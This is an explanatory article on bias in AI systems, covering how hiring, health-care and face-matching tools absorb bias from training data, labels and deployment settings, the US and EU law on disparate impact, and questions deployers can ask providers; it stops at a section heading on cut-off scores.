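# Bias in AI systems: how it enters, how it is measured, and what staff training can do about it

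## What bias in an AI system means and who is expected to notice it

An AI system is biased when it systematically treats or describes groups of people differently in ways that their relevant circumstances do not justify. A hiring tool that passes over qualified women more often than equally qualified men is biased, and so is a chatbot that keeps describing nurses as women and surgeons as men. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, points to harmful cases in hiring, health care and criminal justice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US employers that use algorithms to screen or rank applicants at over 90%.

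A common safeguard is to have a member of staff check the system's output before it takes effect, and to train that person to notice when something is wrong. Whether this works depends partly on what the system does, so it helps to know how such a system produces its outputs.

### How a system learns from examples

The definition of an AI system in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act covers machine-based systems that turn input into predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. Most such systems today rely on machine learning. To build one that tells good applicants from bad ones, for example, programmers give a computer many past examples instead of writing out the rules, and a training program looks for patterns in those examples.

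For a system that sorts people, each training example usually consists of a description of a person and a label, the recorded outcome that the system should learn to predict. The training program calculates a prediction for an example, compares it with the label, and slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The developers then stop adjusting the numbers and give the system descriptions of people whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

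Bommasani and colleagues studied a hiring tool made by a company called pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model using the game records of at least 50 people already working in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the form the researchers analysed, a score above 0.5 became "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend", and the employer then decided whom to interview. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position.

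No step in that procedure measures whether an applicant would do the job well. The model measures how closely somebody's play resembles that of the current staff. If managers chose the current staff on good grounds, resemblance may be a reasonable guide, and if they did not, the model has no other information to go on. (The researchers did not test whether the games predict performance at work.)

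Systems that write text or make images also learn from examples. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns mostly by predicting the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it, and then writes by adding one likely fragment at a time. An image generator learns from pictures and their captions how to produce a picture that fits a description. If most of the engineers in the training material are men, either system is likely to produce a man when a user asks for an engineer.

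This difference affects how people check for bias. A scoring system gives every person a number and a yes or no, so a checker can count how many people in each group got a yes. A request for a short story about a nurse has no correct answer, and one story in which the nurse is a woman does not prove bias, so the checker has to look for a pattern over hundreds of stories. The two kinds of system also overlap. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a plain-language account of the pymetrics study, notes that developers are now building hiring tools with language models and agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps on their own.

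### The meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is error that consistently falls in one direction, whether or not it involves groups of people. Schwartz and colleagues contrast it with random error, which may distort any single result but evens out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, while one that varies by a kilo in either direction is only imprecise.

A system can be biased in the statistical sense but not in the social sense, or the reverse. Suppose that managers at a firm spent years turning down capable older applicants, and that a tool then learns to predict the managers' decisions perfectly. A statistician who checks the tool against those decisions finds no errors and so no bias, yet older applicants keep losing jobs. A tool that overrates every applicant by the same five points is biased in the statistical sense but favours no group. Schwartz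 and colleagues conclude that the statistical view does not cover the full range of risks, which seems right, since a firm could pass every accuracy check and still repeat its own past discrimination.

Much of the difficulty in applying the social sense of bias comes from the words "do not justify". If a translation agency needs French speakers, its tool may recommend fewer applicants from a group in which fewer speak French, and few people would call the tool biased for that. In harder cases, people disagree about which circumstances are relevant, and different fairness formulas can give conflicting answers.

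Stereotyping is output that ascribes traits, roles or worth to people because of their group. The textbook chapter *Fairness* gives the example of language models that assume male healthcare workers are doctors and female ones are nurses. Unfair treatment is a decision that withholds a job, loan, service or liberty from people because of their group, directly or in effect. A screening tool that rejects a qualified applicant because she is a woman treats her unfairly, even if it produces no text about women. A story about a male surgeon denies nobody a job, but stereotyping can lead to unfair treatment. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarise applications, and the summaries call the men decisive and the women supportive, the stereotype may determine who becomes manager.

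Lawyers further divide unfair treatment by how the disadvantage arises. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than others in a similar position because of a legally protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or age. An employer who sets a hiring tool to reject every applicant over 55 is doing this. Disparate impact arises when a rule or tool that looks neutral puts people who share a protected characteristic at a disadvantage without adequate justification.

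The founding American case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion critical of the doctrine, describes the case. The employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for employment. Neither requirement was significantly related to success on the job, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII, the section of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, still prohibited the requirements.

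A claim of this kind that reaches a full hearing now has three steps. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that would reduce the disparity.

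AI can easily produce disparate impact, because leaving sex and ethnicity out of the data does not prevent it. The pymetrics games did not explicitly include demographic information, and the company aimed to remove bias from every model. But Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of the positions they could test had a gap against Black applicants large enough to count as adverse impact under US enforcement guidelines. A gap of that size starts a legal inquiry but does not decide the outcome, since the employer may have a justification.

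How strong the justification must be is disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to decide by race to keep their numbers even. Its main example is a promotion exam at the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, on which white firefighters did better than others. The department threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and the Supreme Court held that this violated the ban on disparate treatment. From such cases the Office concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional, and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. In *Griggs*, by contrast, the Court had concluded that Congress wanted the law to address the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives.

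The opinion has not changed the statute. The National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the disparate-impact rule. But Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to withdraw the federal hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

Europeans call the two forms direct and indirect discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. Under it, a neutral-looking practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage generally needs a legitimate aim, and the means must be "appropriate and necessary". This test is much stricter than requiring a rational business purpose, so the same tool with the same results could be lawful on the Justice Department's reading and unlawful in Europe.

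Disability fits the scheme less well. Schwartz and colleagues explain that American disability claims often concern "screen out", in which one person loses an opportunity because a disability lowers their assessment result. A timed game could screen out an applicant with a hand tremor even if disabled applicants as a group scored as well as everyone else, and a comparison of group averages would not reveal this.

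### The people involved

The EU AI Act distinguishes between the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the pymetrics study, the vendor would be the provider and the 156 employers that used its models would be deployers. An employer that builds a tool for its own hiring is both. Even a deployer that buys its tool from outside may influence how it works. The pymetrics clients, for example, chose which of their employees would serve as positive examples.

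A reviewer is a staff member who sees an AI output and can change it before it takes effect. In hiring, this is usually a recruiter or a manager. How much reviewers see varies widely. The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, far too many for people to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. A recruiter with that many applications may look carefully at everyone the tool recommends and never open the application of someone it wrongly turned down.

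Applicants, the people affected, have the strongest reason to object to a biased tool, but they are badly placed to detect one because they see only their own results. Many may not know that a tool scored them. Schwartz and colleagues write that most Americans are probably unaware that they are dealing with AI in some applications. Much of the responsibility for noticing bias therefore falls to the reviewer.

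Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when their own evidence contradicts it. For example, a recruiter might read a strong CV, see "do not recommend" beside it, and assume that the tool must have detected a problem.

Training is supposed to help by building AI literacy, which means the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy among their staff. However, the amended text, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces in *AI literacy*, does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

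### A CV-screening tool and 1,000 applicants

As an example for the later questions, suppose an employer advertises a job and receives 1,000 applications, 600 from people in group A and 400 from people in group B. The groups could be men and women, or two ethnic groups. The employer has bought a CV-screening tool from a software company, which makes the company the provider and the employer the deployer. The company trained the tool on the CVs of the employer's earlier applicants, each labelled by whether managers had hired that person.

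The tool gives every CV a score and marks the applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". A recruiter then opens the CV with the recommendation beside it, and can overrule the tool in either direction before the employer invites or rejects anyone. The recruiters are the reviewers and the 1,000 applicants are the people affected. This arrangement is generous compared with that of the pymetrics clients, because a person looks at every application the tool would reject.

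The tool can mistakenly recommend people who are unsuited to the job or turn down people who would do it well. Suppose it turns down suitable applicants from group B far more often than suitable applicants from group A. Someone with all 1,000 results and reliable information about who was suitable could calculate the difference in an afternoon. But if ten recruiters divide the applications evenly, each reads about 60 CVs from group A and 40 from group B, one after another, and a wrongly rejected applicant from group B may look like any other borderline case.

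Goodwill and a warning may not be enough for an employer to rely on staff to catch what an AI tool gets wrong. FRA (2025), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, reported from interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries that many providers focus on human oversight to reduce their systems' risks. It called such oversight "not a blanket solution", because the people overseeing a system may rely on it too much or fail to spot its mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues add that human biases are often implicit, so making people aware of bias does not ensure that they can control it. Neither source rules out that well-designed training, combined with a sensible way of organising the review, could do better.

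## Tracing bias to the training data

A system can pick up bias from its training data in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe two imaginary engineers. The first has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The second has a tool that learned from people's past ratings of job candidates and rarely rates women as suitable. He also collects more examples of women, but his tool does not change. The smile detector had learned from too few pictures of women, whereas the rating tool had learned from unfair ratings, and the new examples only added more of them.

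Their framework separates six sources of harm, three of which lie in the data. Historical bias means that the data record the world accurately, but the world contains an inequality that the system ought not to continue. Representation bias means that the data contain too few examples of some group for the system to work well on it. Measurement bias means that the recorded quantities are poor substitutes for what matters, often poorer for one group than for another. One dataset can have all three. (Two of the other sources arise while developers build and test the model, and the last arises in use.)

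### Past decisions

The CV-screening tool in the earlier example learned from CVs labelled by whether managers hired the person. If the managers turned down suitable people from group B, the training data contain many good CVs from group B labelled "not hired". The training program reduces its error by lowering the score for whatever those CVs have in common. The procedure does not distinguish rejections for lack of skill from rejections out of prejudice.

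*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes an early case at St George's Medical School, where an admissions program trained on the school's earlier decisions learned to screen out women and applicants from racial minorities.

A better-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon began to develop in 2014 and abandoned a few years later. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five people familiar with the work. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, mostly by men, and rated new candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain",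 and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but they could still have found other discriminatory ways to sort people. The tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is therefore good evidence of how a model absorbs a preference from old data, though it provides little evidence of how many women lost a job that way.

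More recent studies have found bias in other kinds of hiring tool. The pymetrics models were trained on data from games instead of CVs and still disadvantaged Black applicants in some positions. Chatbots that write and score CVs have a different bias, discussed below.

A model with this kind of bias gives lower scores to applications that contain words or experiences typical of one group, even though these have no bearing on the work. Before training the model, a developer can look for the cause by comparing how often managers hired applicants from each group who had similar qualifications. A gap does not prove prejudice, because the comparison may leave out something relevant, but the developer needs to find out why the hiring decisions differed. The records don't show how rejected applicants would have performed, so if managers wrongly turned down 50 people from group B, the developer can't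 use job performance to detect the mistake.

Accurate data can still produce unwelcome results. In 2018, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women, so an image search for "CEO" would have matched the facts if 5% of the pictures showed women. Suresh and Guttag argue that the data cannot determine whether a search engine should show that proportion, and that the people affected should have a say. Google decided to show a higher proportion of women.

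### Missing and thinly represented groups

Training lowers the average error over all the examples. If a group supplies only 5% of them, its errors contribute little to the average, so a model can have a low average error while performing badly for that group. For example, a model that is right about 95% of the people in the majority and 70% of the people in the small group still has an overall accuracy of almost 94%. This can happen even when the sample matches the population exactly, because a group that is a small share of the population will be an equally small share of the sample.

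Training data often do not match the population a system is used on. Data from smartphone apps leave out many older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, which developers have widely used to train image recognition, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a system trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India than in Western ones. Timing can also skew a sample. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening tool that learns from data collected during a dengue outbreak and later diagnoses dengue too often.

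To separate the effect of a dataset's racial mix from that of its size, Cui, Berg and Amodio, in *Racial Bias in Facial Recognition*, trained the same type of model on equal-sized subsets of two face collections, one that overrepresented White people and one balanced by race. Training on the balanced data led to fewer racial misclassifications. They also tested faces that blended gradually from White to Black. A model trained on the unbalanced collection classified a face as White until it was about 70 to 80% Black, while one trained on balanced data switched closer to the middle. However, the switching point ranged from 30 to 93% depending on which pictures were in the training set, so one trained model is weak evidence about a whole collection.

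A higher error rate for one group is a sign that the training data include too few examples from that group, but an overall accuracy figure hides the difference. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, systems in radiology and dermatology sometimes perform worse on darker skin and underrepresented groups even when their overall accuracy looks high. Developers can find the problem by calculating the error rate for each group, but only if the test data contain enough people from each one. Dark-skinned women made up just 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures in two collections that developers used to test face analysis, so a system could fail on most of them and still score well overall.

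If a model performs worse for a group because it has too little data from that group, collecting more should help. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, built a tool called AEquity that uses a small sample to estimate how much data a model needs to learn the pattern in each group. They tested it on chest X-rays, where a standard model misses more disease in Black patients and in patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Using AEquity to guide data collection narrowed the performance gap by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis.

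More data may not help if the same measurement means different things in different groups, a problem that Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. HbA1c, a blood value that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, differs in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes. A single formula may then fit no group well, even if the developer has data on equally many people from each.

### A label that stands in for something else

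Developers can seldom record exactly what they want to predict, so they use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. Arrests stand in for crime, and grades for success at university. Coston describes a British example in which the Department for Work and Pensions wanted a model to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on what the claimant intended, so the department used inaccurate claims as its proxy, and these included honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the model made systematically more errors for some groups, including by age and disability.

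A proxy does most harm when it follows the real thing more closely in one group than in another. The best-documented case is software that American health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' health records, which outside researchers rarely get. (The course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprints the full article.)

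The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a scheme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. For other patients above the 55th percentile, their own doctors considered whether to enrol them. The software calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The label it was trained to predict was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. This choice seemed reasonable because sick people cost more to treat, insurers already record spending, and the scheme was partly meant to save money.

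Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At equal scores, the two groups had almost the same costs in the following year, so the software would have passed a test against its own label, cost. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

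The health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so patients with equal spending could be unequally sick. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would each cost $8,000 a year. Software that predicts spending perfectly would give both the same score, although the Black patient is sicker. Improving the prediction would not help, because the software predicts spending rather than sickness.

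All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, working hours and child care, and that mistrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients also play a part. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* concludes that cost would have passed a conventional validity check because it is reliable and well measured. Comparing the groups, at equal scores, on an outcome other than the label revealed the bias.

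Before correction, 17.7% of the patients whom the software flagged automatically were Black. The researchers simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

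| What the model learned to predict | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, but the model found somewhat fewer of the expensive patients. The 26.7% is a better guide than the 46.5% to what a new label can achieve, because the 46.5% came from a simulation that used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a working model has to predict.

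The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. By their measure, the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

The doctors who decided on enrolment did much less to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the scheme, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment at the same rates within each score band would have given 18.3%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have given 26.9%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, offers an explanation when discussing a different tool: clinicians see alerts one patient at a time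 and cannot judge from them how a system performs across a population.

The study is now seven years old, but developers still use cost as the label. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* (2022) describes a model for Medicaid patients in Illinois that predicted the total cost of claims. The paper's evidence of success was that, among patients with more than a year of records, 41% of those the model ranked highest were also among those with the highest costs, compared with 29% for an older model. The paper did not compare illness between ethnic groups, so it can't show whether the model was biased. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) presents the same two percentages for "high-cost" patients as evidence that AI is better at finding "high-risk" ones.

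Others have changed the target, meaning the outcome used to rank patients. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) followed 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State. One set of clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of needing emergency or hospital care, while another switched to ranking them by how much the extra support would reduce that risk. The second set had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 patient-months, and the effects were consistent across racial and ethnic groups. The clinics were not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that a better target can make a scheme more effective without leaving one group worse off.

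Developers can also examine a label before they build a model. Gulamali and colleagues applied AEquity to health-claims data from a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race. Black and White patients in the high-risk category differed clearly when the label was total cost, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the label was chronic conditions. The method requires a second possible label to compare with the first.

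An employer could do something similar with the CV-screening tool by tracking the performance of the people it hired. If those from group B regularly outperform those from group A who had the same score, group B applicants have had to be better to earn that score. Supervisors' ratings would be a risky measure of performance because supervisors may share the hiring managers' prejudices.

### The people who supply the labels

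Many labels record someone's judgement. Some developers pay people to sort pictures or rate answers, and others use judgements that professionals made in their ordinary work. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that a diagnosis in a health record can depend on the clinician's circumstances and resources as well as on the disease. Suresh and Guttag point out that doctors are more likely to miss a condition in women when its symptoms include self-reported pain. A model that learns from those records will underestimate how many women have the condition.

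In their face study, Cui, Berg and Amodio tested directly whether labellers' prejudice reaches a model. They asked 1,196 people recruited online to label faces by race, and measured prejudice by how much more warmly each person reported feeling towards White people than towards other groups. The main analysis used the 953 White labellers. One model was trained on labels from the more prejudiced of them and another on labels from the less prejudiced. The model trained on the more prejudiced group's labels classified 72.7% of Black faces correctly, compared with 85.1% for the other model. The two models did not differ significantly on White, East Asian or South Asian faces.

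The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the researchers scored each model against labels from its own group of labellers, and errors in those labels could account for part of the gap. Sorting faces by race is also very different from judging job applicants. Still, the two models had the same architecture, and the difference the researchers set out to test was the labellers' prejudice.

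To find biased labelling, a developer can have several people label the same items and check whether they disagree more for one group than for others. Labellers who share a prejudice will agree with each other, so the developer should also compare the labels, where possible, with something that nobody had to judge, such as a laboratory result.

### Features that reveal the group

Developers often delete the column that records sex or ethnicity, but the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was biased even though it did not use race. One reason is that the remaining features can reveal the group. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that an address often predicts a person's race quite accurately, and that vocabulary can reveal gender or upbringing. On a CV, the school, the sports club, a career break and the choice of verbs may do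 the same.

These features do the most harm when the label is also unfair. If managers rejected people because they belonged to group B, a model can predict the rejections better by using features that indicate membership in group B, and training will lead it to use any that help. Amazon's repair was uncertain because removing the word "women's" eliminated only one indicator of gender, and training on the old data still favored the use of others.

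Deleting every feature that correlates with the group is seldom practical. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, give the example of parole decisions, where the number of previous offences is relevant but may reflect biased policing. They write that developers may have to "either remove all data or keep biased data". Hiring presents the same difficulty with years of experience, because women have on average taken more time out for children.

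A simple check is to train a second model to predict the group from the remaining features. If it predicts well, deleting the group column has achieved little. That does not prove that the first model uses the information, so Coston proposes testing the model's scores. The test compares how well a score predicts a legitimate outcome, such as a student's later grades, with how well it predicts gender or race. The model passes if its score is clearly better at predicting the legitimate outcome. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failure to pass is inconclusive, since the sample may be too small, and a pass does not show that the model is fair. The test guards only against using a tool that supposedly predicts success but really sorts people by group.

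Developers can also list details that should not affect a model's output and test whether they do. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) compiled 32 of them for language models that judge how urgently a patient needs treatment. They include the type of insurance, which can indicate income, and arrival by ambulance, which can indicate access to care. Compiling such a list takes considerable judgement, because arrival by ambulance may also mean that the patient is very ill.

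All these checks require data on who belongs to which group. A provider that never collected this data, or deleted it to appear neutral, cannot run them directly. It is better to keep the group column out of the model but available to the people who test the model.

### Web text and images

Language models and image generators learn mostly from text and pictures on the internet, and they absorb the associations between groups and roles in that material. Loftus and colleagues recall that earlier language systems associated men with "computer programmer" and women with "homemaker". Such associations are a form of historical bias when they match the world, but the internet can also misrepresent the world.

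In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied stereotypes about age because they could check them against facts. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. The researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, covering 3,495 occupations and social roles. Women looked younger than men in every source. Among celebrities, whose birth dates are public, the women pictured were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. In the sales industry, women were older than men in the census data for each year examined, but looked younger in Google Images.

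The same link appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, roles more associated with men were also more associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match). Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

To see whether this carries over into hiring, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations in June 2024, half for women's names and half for men's. They matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and implied age. On average, the women on the CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. ChatGPT then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. It gave the highest scores to older men, but scored young women higher than young men.

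The differences in score were small. Each additional year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's CV than to a woman's, or just over one point across 30 years. A point may decide who gets an interview when hundreds of similar candidates are ranked, but the experiment used CVs invented by ChatGPT, not those of real applicants. The figures also describe GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model that several generations of models have since replaced. They still show what kind of bias to look for. A reviewer would struggle to see it, because a CV for a woman of 38 looks normal and the pattern appears only in the average over thousands of CVs.

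The researchers also tested the effect on people by asking 459 Americans to search for pictures online. Among those who searched for an occupation, participants who chose a picture of a woman estimated the average age of people in that occupation to be 5.46 years lower than those who chose a picture of a man. Stereotypes in online material can therefore influence both an AI system and the staff who are supposed to check it.

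### Tuning on human preferences

After this first stage of training, developers usually tune a chatbot on human preferences. The model writes two or more answers to a question, and people choose the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjust the chatbot to produce more of them. The raters are labellers, so their prejudices can enter the system here. If they find a confident tone more convincing from a man, the chatbot may learn to give men that tone in what it writes.

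Tuning can also reduce stereotyping. A rater who sees an insult or a crude generalisation about a group can reject it, and the chatbot learns to avoid such answers. Tuning works much less well on a bias that no single answer reveals. A rater comparing two CVs that a chatbot wrote for a female engineer has no reason to object if one makes her a year or two younger than it would have made a man. The chatbot can therefore become more polite about women while its answers still reflect the same assumptions about them.

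The CV experiment is consistent with this, because ChatGPT still linked gender with age after preference tuning. But Guilbeault and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after tuning, so their study does not show whether tuning weakened the link, strengthened it or had no effect. In its summary of the study, Stanford University (2025) reports that the researchers criticise companies for relying too much on simple filters. A deployer should not take a chatbot's refusal to tell a sexist joke as evidence that it will treat applications from women and men alike.

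### Questions for the provider

Deployers rarely get to see the training data, but they can ask about it before signing a contract. The answers should be specific enough to check.

1. **Who is in the data?** The provider should give the number of people from each group, and say where and when it collected the records. Data from Boston may not suit an employer in Indianapolis, to use an example from Suresh and Guttag, and 30-year-old data from Boston may no longer suit Boston.
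2. **What exactly does the label record?** "Job performance" is too vague. The label might be a manager's decision to hire, a supervisor's rating or the length of time a person stayed, and each can be unfair in its own way.
3. **With what other outcome have you compared the scores?** The comparison should cover each group separately, at equal scores. Accuracy on the label alone would not have exposed the health-care software.
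4. **Who did the labelling?** Useful details include the instructions, the number of people who judged each item, and whether they disagreed more about some groups than others.
5. **How well do the remaining features predict the group?** A provider that answers only that it removed sex and ethnicity has not addressed the question.
6. **Who is in the test data?** Results for a group mean little if it contains a handful of people. The provider should report the numbers along with the error rates.
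7. **What did you test after the last round of tuning?** For a chatbot or image generator, the tests should use the finished product on the kind of task the deployer has in mind, with enough outputs to reveal a difference in averages.
8. **Which of our own data will you use?** If the provider trains the tool on the deployer's past hiring decisions or current staff, the deployer has to answer the first four questions itself.

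## Tracing bias to the setting in which the system is used

Even complete answers to those questions describe the system only as the provider built and tested it. The deployer then decides whom to use it on, what to use it for, which cut-off and instructions to set, and what to show staff. Any of these choices can make an acceptable system unfair.

### People and pictures unlike those in the test

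A mismatch between the training data and the people being scored can also arise after the tool comes into use. Suppose the employer with the CV-screening tool starts recruiting abroad. The tool gives points for a national school-leaving certificate, because managers used to hire people who had one. Applicants with an equally good foreign certificate get no points, even though nobody has changed the tool.

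Face-matching software used by the UK police shows a less obvious effect. Officers compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs, and the software returns a list of similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs.

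If the suspect is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to the wrong person, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect. A force that searches mainly for Black men will therefore mostly list innocent Black men. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 20% of the wrong people at the top of the lists were Black women and 13% were White men. When the laboratory kept the same software but reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, Black women made up 4% and White men 47%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

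Picture quality also matters. The volunteers' pictures were sharp, and when a volunteer was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Police pictures are often worse. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that inspectors found officers uploading blurred images and images with several faces. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of Scottish custody pictures from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face matching. The near-perfect laboratory result is a poor guide to searches with blurred pictures, and it doesn't measure whether blur causes more errors for some groups than others.

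A deployer can spot a mismatch by comparing the people and inputs the system now receives with those in the provider's test. This comparison needs to be repeated over time. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that employers should ideally let a random subset of applicants past the screening stage and see how they fare. She thought this was probably worth doing regularly, since the algorithm is unlikely to change as fast as the work.

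### A new purpose

A system can be good enough for one job and harmful in another. Police face search, for example, is meant to suggest leads. If the search has no minimum match score, it returns a full list even when the person sought is not in the database, and the person at the top is an innocent lookalike. That does little damage if an officer treats the name as a tip and looks for other evidence, but an officer who treats it as proof may arrest the lookalike. When officers treat matches as proof, groups with more false matches face more wrongful arrests.

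An officer who compares the two faces and finds them alike adds little evidence, because the software picked that person for the resemblance. A phone record or a fingerprint, for example, would be independent evidence.

*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes wrongful arrests in a US city where police treated possible matches as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. According to Bot Mutiny, the British inspectors similarly found that some investigators did not know the results were intelligence rather than evidence, and that officers relied on them too heavily in a small number of cases. British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

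The same thing could happen in an office if the employer later used the CV tool's scores to choose whom to promote. The model learned whom managers used to hire, which may have little to do with who would manage well. This change in use usually shows in the paperwork. For example, a case file may give the score or match as the reason for a decision, with no other evidence gathered before someone acted on it.

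### The cut-off score

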